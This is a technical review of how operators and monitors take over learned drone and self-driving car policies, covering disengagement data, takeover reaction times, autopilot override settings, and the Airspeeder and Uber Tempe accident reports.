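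In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Harris treated each disengagement in these reports as a malfunction and wrote that a self-driving car had failed about every three hours. If "failed" means that the car would have crashed, this amounts to setting c at 1. Waymo's simulations put c below 0.001, but they covered a much broader set of takeovers, because Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode was switched off, for any reason. Their percentages imply at least 27,000 takeovers around Phoenix, or one every 226 miles or less. Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles in California in the same year, according to Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020). The roads were different, but most of that gap must come from how takeovers were defined.

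Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In 2020, miles per disengagement rose to 29,945 at Waymo and from 12,221 to 28,520 at its rival Cruise, according to The Robot Report. The software may well have improved, but the pandemic also shut down many operations for part of the year, and Waymo drove less than half as far in California as in 2019. Schwall and colleagues left 2020 out of their supervised data because the traffic around Phoenix was unusual. The counts are also small, with 21 disengagements for Waymo and 27 for Cruise, so chance alone could explain the difference between the companies. The 95% range for Waymo's figure is about 20,000 to 48,000 miles.

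Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on self-driving cars, objects to comparing companies at all. He argues in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* that a company could improve its disengagement figure by driving easy motorway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a critique by the law firm Fenwick, adds that companies lacked guidance on how to describe a disengagement. Smith's argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives, though they have an obvious interest in discrediting the numbers. A safety driver who knows that every takeover will count against the company also has a reason to delay taking over.

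California has now dropped disengagement reports under rules the DMV finalised on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says this is because the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement more narrowly, as a detected failure or a takeover that safety required. If official descriptions of the rule differ this much, companies probably applied it differently too.

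Under the new rules adopted by the California DMV, companies must report monthly on each takeover that responds to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause of each takeover, whatever their simulations predict about the outcome. This is sensible, because a company that could use its own simulations to decide which takeovers counted would in effect be choosing its own c. The duty starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day the DMV finalised them.

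The change should remove a lot of noise, but it may also remove the takeovers that matter most for a learned policy. When a drone's policy steers towards a branch, the sensors and motors are usually working and the policy has selected a bad action. Waymo's four right-turn collisions look similar. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so a company might report such cases, but it could also reasonably decide that the system was working as designed and leave them out.

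Another of the new reports suits drones better. While testing, companies must record every time the automated system brakes hard on a faster road. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A sensor detects this, so a safety driver's trust or nervousness affects the count only if the driver takes over before the car brakes. A drone could log its closest approach to an obstacle in the same way, along with how fast it was closing in. If the intervention rate falls but the drone still passes just as close to branches, the operator's behaviour has probably changed more than the policy has.

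## Human experiments: how quickly and reliably operators take over

Each step in taking over a drone takes time. The operator has to notice that the drone is heading somewhere it shouldn't, judge whether the policy will correct itself, and move a hand to the switch. The radio link then has to carry the command, and the policy keeps flying the drone until the command arrives. Even then, the drone has to tilt before it can slow down.

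### The distance a takeover needs

If t is the total time for these steps, v the drone's speed and a its braking acceleration, the drone needs a clear distance of

d = v × t + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance flown before the drone responds, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 1 second, with 3 seconds for comparison.

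| Speed | Flown in 1 second | Braking distance | Total | Total with a 3-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s (favoured by the 2018 simulator's reward) | 0.2 m | 0.004 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 0.6 m/s (orchard drone) | 0.6 m | 0.04 m | 0.64 m | 1.84 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |

Low speed is therefore a safety measure, because it gives the operator more time to react. With 2 metres of clear air ahead, the operator has almost 10 seconds at 0.2 metres per second and a little over 3 seconds at 0.6. At 10 metres per second, nobody could react fast enough, because braking alone takes 10 metres. Wei and colleagues chose 0.6 metres per second partly to give their pilot enough time to react.

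The formula assumes that the drone holds its speed while the operator reacts. The orchard drone's autopilot does this, but the policy in the 2018 study controls the tilt and can accelerate the drone by about 1 metre per second every second. If a drone moving at 0.2 metres per second tilts fully towards a pillar, it covers 0.7 metres during a one-second reaction and reaches 1.2 metres per second. Braking adds another 0.14 metres, which brings the total to 0.84 metres, four times the figure in the table. The distance would be even longer without the tilt limit.

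The orchard pilot also doesn't normally brake. While collecting training data, the pilot corrects only the turn, which Wei and colleagues capped at 45 degrees per second because their tracking camera tended to lose track of the drone's position in faster turns. At 0.6 metres per second, the tightest turn has a radius of about 0.76 metres. If the pilot takes one second to react, the drone travels another 0.6 metres before turning, so it needs nearly 1.4 metres, plus half its width, to avoid something wide and directly ahead.

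The link and the aircraft add delays that vary between systems. Wang and colleagues report a delay of up to 0.4 seconds, but most of that is the policy's image processing, which the operator's commands bypass. They don't report the delay of the remote-control link. In Ross and colleagues' forest flights, the drone was still rolling hard to the left after it had passed the tree it was avoiding. They attribute this to latency. An operator who takes over at such a moment has to cancel the old manoeuvre before starting a new one.

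### Measured takeover times

Skilled drone pilots can respond in much less than 1 second when they are already flying. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced racers and found that their steering commands followed their eye movements by 0.22 seconds on average. The racers had their hands on the sticks and knew where the next gate was. An operator who has to decide whether to intervene will take longer, so 0.22 seconds is best treated as a lower limit.

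Test drivers of automated cars are closer to the drone operator's situation, since their job is to watch a machine and take over when it fails. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of disengagements and accidents, reports how long they took to gain manual control after the car alerted them to a system failure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers and cites a larger analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

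| People | Average time | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Google test drivers, 165 takeovers | 0.83 s | Standard deviation 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz test drivers, 487 takeovers | 0.84 s | Standard deviation 0.90 s |
| Drivers in the literature, 520 cases | 2.72 s | Study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |

The averages for the two companies are almost the same, but the spread at Mercedes-Benz is much wider. Its standard deviation is larger than its average, and because takeover times can't be negative, a few takeovers must have taken far longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues say this is typical, and that designing for the average leaves slower drivers without enough time. For Mercedes-Benz, the average plus two standard deviations is about 2.6 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a drone would cover 26 metres in that time, compared with about 8 metres in the average time.

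Operators who supervise vehicles other than cars can be slower. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* reports an average response time of 4.83 seconds in tests of a decision aid for ships. The tests involved two operators and sixteen events, too few to tell us much about people in general, but the result shows why a team shouldn't assume 1 second without measuring its own operators.

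The takeover times from the car studies probably underestimate a drone operator's, because the drivers were timed from an alert. In the flights described here, the drone gives no alert, so the operator also has to notice the problem. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which looks at a drone-controller setting, says the findings from driving should apply to drones, but that a drone operator generally has more sources of information to take in first.

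The operator's viewpoint matters too. A driver sits inside the car and looks where it is going. A pilot who watches a drone from the ground has to judge the gap between it and a branch from a distance, and when the drone flies towards the pilot, its left is the pilot's right. Wei and colleagues wanted their pilot to see through the drone's camera, but trees weakened the Wi-Fi signal, which would have delayed the video.

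On the other hand, many of the drivers in the 520 cases were doing something else when the request came, such as a task designed to distract them. A drone operator has no other job during a flight, so they should need less time to work out what is happening.

### Catching failures without an alert

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the drone operator's task because its simulated car failed without any alert. The car drove itself round a bend and, at some point in each 15-second trial, began to steer slightly too much or too little. The driver had to notice and take control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Mole and colleagues varied the steering error so that the car would leave the road quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

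Let F be the number of seconds the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. On average, the time left when drivers took over was

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × F.

The reaction time is F minus the time left. Drivers reacted after about 1.6 seconds when F was 3 seconds, and after about 2.7 seconds when F was 4.7 seconds. For each extra second available, they took 0.64 seconds longer to react and had 0.36 seconds more left over.

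This weakens the case for low speed a little. A slower drone gives the operator more time, but the operator will probably spend part of it waiting to see what happens. Low speed still increases the margin, though by less than the formula predicts. The relationship comes from steering a simulated car, however, and there is no reason to expect the same 0.36 in an orchard.

Choosing the quickest operator solves only part of the problem, because even that person will sometimes be slow. In Mole's results, about 61% of the variation in the safety margin came from the same driver reacting differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. Mole and colleagues warn that their sample was small, so these shares are approximate.

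In some trials, the drivers also counted target letters they heard. This reduced the average margin by about 0.1 seconds and made drivers steer about 12% less for the same margin. These effects are small, but the task left the drivers' eyes free. A drone operator who looks down at a telemetry screen may lose much more than 0.1 seconds.

Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but the model that Mole and colleagues fitted to the data predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures. The drivers also had an advantage over real operators because they knew a steering error was coming within seconds.

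### Watching a policy that rarely fails

People are worse at catching failures when they have to watch for a long time and little happens. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied this with tasks modelled on watching a radar screen, and found that people miss more faint, infrequent signals as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. This is called the vigilance decrement. Later laboratory experiments found that people who monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks missed more of its failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied.

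This suggests that the operator's task gets harder as the policy improves. An untrained policy makes a mistake every few seconds, which keeps the operator alert and in practice, but a good one may fly for an hour before it needs help. The gaps can be much longer with self-driving cars. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo recorded 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles in California in 2019. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one every 440 hours. Waymo counted events much more broadly around Phoenix, where the rate works out at one every seven or eight hours, so its operators had more practice than the California figure suggests.

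The late corrections that Wei and colleagues saw in the orchard came from difficulty judging when to intervene, not from inattention. When a policy early in training flies straight at a tree, it is obviously making a mistake. A better policy may also head towards the tree but turn in time, so the pilot has to wait longer to see whether it will turn. Rest breaks would help with boredom but would not make this judgement easier.

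Several factors limit the danger. A drone heading for a tree is a clear signal, and the operator only has to watch for short periods. The orchard drone's battery lasts 13 minutes, and a round of training in the 2018 study took about eight. A better policy also gives the operator fewer emergencies to miss. Suppose a policy gets into trouble in 20 of every 100 flights and the operator misses 5% of these emergencies, so one flight in 100 ends in a crash. If, after more training, the policy gets into trouble in only 2 of every 100 flights but the operator misses 20% of the emergencies, the crash rate falls to 0.4 in 100.

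The improved policy would crash more often than the old one only if the operator missed more than half of the emergencies. The danger is that the team will respond to the improvement by flying faster or closer to people, while still counting on the operator to react as he did in the first week.

To find out how an operator performs after a quiet spell, researchers have to make failures rare in the experiment. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar with 32 instrument-rated pilots at a simulated control station for an unmanned aircraft. The pilots had to find and photograph hot spots for a fire-fighting mission, and five other aircraft set off traffic alerts while they worked, so the alerts were relatively unexpected. A drone team could do the same by occasionally adding a deliberate steering fault to ordinary sessions, at low speed and with a net to protect people, and recording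 how long the operator takes to respond. The team should report the slowest responses as well as the average.

### Early and late takeovers

An operator who wants to avoid every crash has to step in early, and will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong. NASA describes the same trade-off for remote pilots who rely on traffic alerts. Earlier alerts may help them keep a safe distance from other aircraft, but can also lead to more unnecessary manoeuvres.

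The trade-off gets worse in tight spaces. In the densest orchard where Wei and colleagues flew, the rows are 4.6 metres apart, so a drone in the middle has at most 2.3 metres on either side, and less where there are branches. A pilot who took over whenever an obstacle was within 2 metres would hardly ever let the policy fly. Higher speeds also make the trade-off worse, because the operator has to decide from further away, when it is harder to tell whether the policy will turn in time.

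In the dense forest, the drone flown by Ross and colleagues passed a tree every 5 metres on average, or roughly every three seconds at 1.5 metres per second. It had to steer around 62% of them. The pilot therefore saw the drone approach a tree and turn away many times in each flight, and had to pick out the few approaches that would end in a collision.

A correct turn can also look wrong to an operator. In one of Ross and colleagues' flights, the drone passed a tree on the left, although they describe the right as the more intuitive side. The drone was still drifting left from its previous turn, so going right would have been harder. An operator who didn't notice the drift might have taken over and steered right, which would have been a worse choice.

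Needless takeovers of this kind inflate the intervention rate. In a one-minute flight, one two-second takeover adds 3.3 percentage points. Under the 2018 algorithm, the policy also loses 100 points (20 steps at 5 points each), so it learns to avoid a place where it was flying well.

Late takeovers cause crashes, and the ones that succeed may still produce poor training data. In Mole's experiment, drivers with half as much time left turned the wheel about 80% further. Recordings of late rescues will therefore include both hard and gentle turns, depending on how long the operator waited. A policy that copies them can learn from both if its camera shows how close the obstacle is. If it can't estimate distance well, it may learn a turn somewhere in between, which is too gentle when the obstacle is close.

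Wei and colleagues suggest adding a computer aid to make the pilot's decisions more consistent. An automatic takeover could go further and apply the same threshold every time. But an alert that leaves the takeover to a person has to come early enough for that person to act. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two of the cars tested alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

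### The first seconds at the controls

An operator who takes over in time may still fly badly at first. When pilots labelled flights for Ross and colleagues while the policy kept control, they could easily say whether the drone should go left or right, but without feedback they often chose too sharp a turn. Their reaction time also delayed the labels, which mattered more at higher speeds.

Like a pilot who is only labelling the flight, an operator about to take over can move the stick without affecting the drone, so the first command is partly a guess. If the operator is already holding the stick hard over when the switch changes, the drone receives the whole command at once. Feedback begins immediately afterwards, so the operator can correct a bad guess, which the labelling pilot can't do.

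*ROVE* examines this period for a humanoid robot that erases a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. When a supervisor expects a failure, the robot pauses. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, matches the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control, and software smooths the first movements. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back or needed time to adjust. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

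Training the robot on all of these corrections with HG-DAgger, which treats every human action during a takeover as a good example, made it succeed less often on both tasks than training on demonstrations alone. The resulting policy also tended to hesitate, as the operators had.

The *ROVE* method learns from the same takeovers but tries to pick out the good parts. It trains a value function V, which estimates how well things will go from a given state, by minimising

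|τ − 1{target < V}| × (target − V)².

The target is the outcome estimated from the recording, and the term in braces is 1 when V is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, V converges to the average outcome. With a higher τ, guessing too low is penalised more than guessing too high. If half the recoveries from some state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the average is 5, but a τ of 0.9 gives a V of 9. V then reflects what a good recovery can achieve, and hesitant actions compare poorly with it. The method marks the 30% of actions that compare best with V as good examples and trains the policy to favour them.

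Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. The researchers also tested where to place the penalty that marks a takeover as a failure. With the other settings unchanged, success fell from 65% to 50% when they moved it from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover. The difference is three trials out of 20, so it is weak evidence about timing. The finding that plain copying did poorly on both tasks is more convincing.

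Drone operators should adapt more easily, since moving two sticks is much simpler than controlling a humanoid's whole body and hands. But they can't pause the drone while they get ready, so their hesitation happens in flight. This hesitation also makes up a larger share of the data as the policy improves. After the third round in the orchard, the pilot's corrections totaled only about 40 seconds of flying.

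In Mole's experiment, drivers turned the wheel furthest an average of 0.64 seconds after taking over. The first second of a takeover can contain both the operator's hesitation and the turn that saves the drone, so the team should judge the actions by their results rather than delete that second from every takeover before training.

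## Engineering documents and accident reports: how overrides are built and how they fail

An operator who reacts in time still depends on the switch, the radio link, the autopilot and the motor electronics. Some of this equipment is idle for most of a flight, so its faults can stay hidden until the operator needs it.

### From the switch to the motors

On a typical small drone, the operator's transmitter reads the positions of its sticks and switches many times a second and sends them by radio. A receiver on the drone passes them to the autopilot, a small computer dedicated to flight control. The autopilot compares the tilt and turn the operator commands with what its gyroscopes measure, and calculates how much thrust each motor should produce. Electronic speed controllers convert those figures into current for the motors.

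The learned policy usually runs on a separate, more powerful computer, because camera images need more processing than an autopilot can manage. That computer also sends its commands to the autopilot, which therefore receives both the operator's and the policy's commands, along with a switch position. The autopilot, not the other computer, should choose which commands to follow.

A team could instead connect the receiver to the policy's computer and let a program there choose whose commands to follow. But if that computer froze or overheated, the operator's commands would stop along with the policy's. Researchers also change its software often, perhaps after every round of training, and any change could break the override. Autopilot software changes less often, and many other people fly with it.

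The switch also shouldn't send the operator's commands straight to the motors, because nobody can balance a quadrotor by setting four motor speeds by hand. The commands have to go through the controller that keeps the drone stable, as they did on the 2018 drone. This is harder when the policy sets the motor speeds itself, because the stabilising controller doesn't control the drone until the override begins and has to start from whatever attitude the drone is in.

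### What the autopilot does with an override

PX4 gives the operator several ways to intervene, and it reacts automatically when it loses the radio link or when the drone leaves a permitted area. Any of these interventions or reactions can make the situation worse if it happens in the wrong place.

| Mechanism | What the autopilot does | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the sticks | Leaves the automatic mode and follows the sticks | The team relies on it but has not enabled it for the mode the policy uses |
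| Mode switch | Changes to the flight mode assigned to that switch position | The assigned mode holds position, and the position estimate is wrong |
| Return after a lost link | Climbs to a set height and flies back to the take-off point | There are branches or a ceiling overhead |
| Landing after a lost link | Descends where it is | There are people or water below |
| Geofence (a virtual boundary) | Holds, returns, lands or cuts the motors at the boundary | The position error is larger than the gap between the boundary and the nearest obstacle |
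| Motor kill | Stops the motors at once | The drone is heavy, high up or above people |

Moving the sticks is the most natural way for an operator to take over, but it needs particular care with a learned policy. On multicopters, PX4 by default lets stick movements interrupt its own automatic modes but not Offboard, the mode in which an outside computer flies the drone. An operator who has practised on ordinary automatic missions could therefore move the sticks in an emergency and get no response. A separate mode switch avoids this. Defaults can change between versions, so a team should check the settings on its own aircraft.

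A team can also set PX4 to ignore loss of the operator's radio link in Offboard mode. That makes sense for a long automatic survey out of radio range, but on a drone that learns under supervision, the setting would let the policy keep flying with nobody able to stop it.

PX4 checks that the outside computer is still sending commands, and reacts if they stop. But a program stuck in a loop can keep resending an old command indefinitely and still pass the check. The policy's program should therefore label each command with the time when the camera image it is based on was taken, and a small independent program should stop forwarding commands when that image is too old.

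The right lost-link action depends on where the drone is flying. Climbing before flying home is sensible in an open field, but in Wei and colleagues' orchard it would send a drone flying at head height up into the branches. Hovering and then landing would be better there, if the drone can estimate its position without a clear view of the sky.

### A kill switch that did nothing

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes an override that failed to stop an aircraft. An Australian company was demonstrating the Airspeeder, a 95 kg quadcopter three metres long, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on 4 July 2019. The aircraft had no learned policy. A pilot flew it by remote control, and a colleague beside him was ready to operate a kill switch.

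About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft levelled off without any command from the pilot. He told his colleague, who tried the kill switch, but it did not work. The aircraft then climbed for more than four minutes, to roughly 8,000 feet, and entered airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field, 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt.

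The aircraft climbed because of how its designers had handled a lost link. If the link dropped, the flight controller would level the aircraft and hold each motor at its last throttle setting. The designers preferred this to an immediate fall because it gave the pilot a chance to regain the link, but an aircraft that lost contact while climbing would keep climbing until its battery ran out. The aircraft had no satellite positioning, so it could not return home or stay within a boundary, and the kill switch was the only backup.

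Parts of the kill switch's design were sound. It had its own battery and its own radio frequency, 433 MHz, while the pilot's controls used 915 MHz. It worked by opening a relay that supplied power to the flight controller. Without power, the flight controller would send no commands to the speed controllers, and the motors would stop.

No one could tell a broken kill switch from a working one until they tried to use it. The radio link ran only from the ground to the aircraft, so the aircraft could not confirm that it was receiving the signal. The designers had also wired the relay to stay closed if the kill switch lost power, because they didn't want a faulty kill switch to bring down a healthy aircraft. The AAIB would have preferred the opposite wiring, in which a dead kill switch cuts the power, and would also have had the aircraft cut its motors automatically if it lost the pilot's link.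 It was better for the 95 kg aircraft to fall onto an empty runway than to fly away.

That reasoning is right for the Airspeeder but doesn't carry over directly to a small training drone. If every brief radio dropout made a 1.6 kg drone fall, the team would lose a lot of drones, and somebody would probably bypass the kill switch. A two-way link is a better compromise. The drone can report several times a second that it is receiving the kill signal, stay on the ground if it isn't, and land if the signal disappears in flight.

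The controls and the kill switch were also less independent than their separate radio frequencies suggested, because both circuits sat in the same box, where vibration or a shock could have damaged them at once. If each failed on one flight in a hundred and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together on one flight in 10,000, but a shared cause would make that more frequent. The day before the accident, the box had been in another Airspeeder when that aircraft landed hard, and the company moved it to the accident aircraft without inspecting the control systems. An independent electronics specialist found that the boards failed every class of the industry's workmanship standard, and the kill switch relied on loose jumper wires, any one of which could have disabled it by coming off.

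The AAIB could not establish why control was lost. After the crash, investigators found that the kill switch's relay and one of its battery leads had come off the circuit board. The switch worked in every test once they reattached them, so the parts may have come off in the air or on impact. The company investigated too and blamed a radio conflict, probably caused by incorrect settings. The pilot's transmitter was in the wrong mode for Europe and was sending at 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power used in Australia. In open air that would cut the range to about a tenth, but the AAIB still expected the range to be enough for this flight.

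The aircraft had no flight recorder, which might have settled the question. Even the use of the kill switch was disputed. In its first report to the regulator, the company claimed that the crew chose not to press it because the aircraft was over the crowd, but the chief pilot later confirmed that events had gone differently. A drone that learns under supervision should record both the switch position the transmitter sent and the one the autopilot received, because a difference between them shows that the operator tried to take over and failed.

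### Limits that don't need an operator

The Airspeeder also had a speed limit that was not enforced. The regulator had set it at 11 metres per second, but the aircraft averaged 12.9 during the display and reached 25.

This mattered because the safety area depended on somebody pressing the kill switch in time. An aircraft without power takes about 2 seconds to fall from the maximum permitted height of 20 metres, and at 11 metres per second it travels 22 metres horizontally as it falls. Spectators stood 75 metres from the edge of the display area, and the first 45 metres of that distance were a buffer zone.

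| Speed towards the spectators | Distance travelled while falling | Time to press the switch and stay in the buffer | Time to press it and fall short of the spectators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (permitted) | 22 m | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s (planned by the company) | 34 m | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 m/s (highest reached) | 50 m | None | About 1 s |

The last figure extends the AAIB's calculation to the highest speed. European guidance that was not yet in force assumed a reaction time of 2 seconds, which is barely short enough at the permitted speed. The company's procedure for a lost signal would have taken longer, because the pilot had to repeat a code word over the radio and try to regain the link by moving closer before telling a colleague to use the switch.

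A limit inside the autopilot applies on every flight, whatever the pilot intends. Limits on height and speed need sensors to measure them, which the Airspeeder lacked. A tilt limit needs only the motion sensors that keep the aircraft level, and it indirectly restricts speed because a multicopter has to lean further to fly faster. It is probably the easiest protection for a team training a drone to add, as long as the autopilot applies it to the policy's commands. The operator may need a looser limit than the policy, since a rescue sometimes requires harder braking than normal flight.

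### Runtime assurance

Fixed limits can't prevent a drone from flying slowly into a tree. Runtime assurance adds a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted backup controller. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 sets out this arrangement for aircraft functions too complex to verify directly. The arrangement is attractive for a learned policy because engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the policy.

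When a drone approaches an obstacle, the monitor could take over once the remaining distance falls to the reaction distance plus the braking distance, with a margin for measurement error. The same calculation applies to a human takeover, but a monitor reacts much faster. With the same braking as before and no margin, cutting the reaction time from one second to a tenth of a second shortens the takeover distance from 20 metres to 11 at 10 metres per second, and from 0.64 metres to 0.1 at 0.6 metres per second. The monitor can therefore leave the policy in control for longer and still stop the drone in time, which should mean fewer needless takeovers.

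The rule for giving control back needs a larger distance than the rule for taking it. If both rules used the same distance, the drone would hover at the boundary while control passed rapidly back and forth.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a recovery is about to become impossible, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It intervenes only at the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn.

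That is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in flight, but the F-16's task is easier in one respect, because mountains are fixed and can be mapped in advance. A drone in an orchard has to detect thin branches in flight, and if the monitor uses the same camera and image processing as the policy, it will probably miss the same branches. An ultrasonic sensor or a laser rangefinder gives the monitor a separate source of information. Similarly, the backup controller can't hover accurately if a bad position estimate caused the collision risk.

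### A safety driver looking at a phone

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines a crash in which neither the automatic system nor the human acted in time. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Like the Airspeeder crash, it did not involve a drone learning in flight. The vehicle was a car, and its software was under development but was not learning as it drove. The safety driver, however, had much the same job as a drone's operator.

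| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar first detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and, by design, holds back its braking for 1 second |
| About 1 s | The safety driver looks up |
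| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It had tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

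Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was not designed to brake hard to lessen the impact.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the same maximum braking, this would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph. Engineers who tune a monitor to avoid false alarms can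 easily leave it too weak to help in a real emergency.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, though even partial success would have made a great difference. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

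A drone team that adds a monitor must also decide which commands take priority. The operator's commands should normally override the monitor's, because the operator may know that the monitor is reacting to a false reading, and the monitor's should normally override the policy's. The team should settle this order before the first flight and test what happens when all three give conflicting commands.

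According to the NTSB, an attentive person would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly towards the crash site could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have taken nearly 10 seconds to cover at 45 mph. But the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

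Uber's rules should have prevented this. Uber banned safety drivers from using phones and required them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. An inward-facing camera recorded them, but managers seldom checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even these occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year, so the company should have known that the problem was common.

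A few months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its cars. That person sat in the passenger seat and took notes on a laptop, and Uber decided that a tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone. Uber overlooked that the second person would also have noticed a driver watching television.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Anyone designing an override can learn more from Uber's failures. With Volvo's automatic brakes switched off, Uber depended on the safety driver in an emergency, but it did little to make sure the driver was watching. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, monitored their attention live, kept Volvo's automatic brakes on and drove at no more than 25 mph. It also reported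 no rise in false alarms after removing the one-second delay, though the lower speed gave the system more time to confirm a hazard.

### Letting a learned module decide

A monitor with a fixed rule can only take over in situations that its designers have described. Some robotics researchers instead train a second learned system to decide when to intervene. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, did this for a robot arm that learns tasks such as inserting a tube and folding a towel. Their module estimates how close the task is to success, as a value V between 0 and 1, and takes over when V has stopped rising. It computes a risk score

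R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ × (ε − ΔVᵢ),

where ΔVᵢ is the change in V at each of the last few steps, counting back from the present, ε is the progress expected per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. When the score is high enough, the module looks up a similar situation in its memory and steers the arm towards a state from which an earlier attempt went well.

This reduced the share of steps that a human controlled from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 attempts at each of five tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

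The score measures lack of progress, which is a poor guide to danger in flight. A drone flying quickly towards its destination is making good progress even if it is about to hit a branch. The factor (1 − V) also reduces the score as the task nears completion. If progress stalls completely, the score at V = 0.9 is a fifth of the score at V = 0.5. That suits a robot arm making small final adjustments, but a drone needs more supervision as it lands. Deng and colleagues say they are looking for unproductive behaviour rather than unsafe states, so a drone team would have to train a different estimate on data that includes crashes or near-crashes.

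*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of the first module, which is that it stays fixed while the policy improves. The new module keeps learning alongside the policy. At each decision point it chooses between letting the policy act, guiding the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and running a pre-programmed routine. Both kinds of help carry a penalty, so the module learns to use them only when the benefit outweighs it.

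This creates a risk that the module will always choose the reliable help, so that improvements in the policy go undetected. Lin and colleagues therefore switch the automatic help off for short periods. These periods become longer if the arm makes enough progress and stays close to the demonstrated path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or a safety stop occurs. A drone could use the same schedule, starting with a second or two in open air. This would provide some evidence about unassisted flight throughout training, but the periods are not a normal test because a person can still take over.

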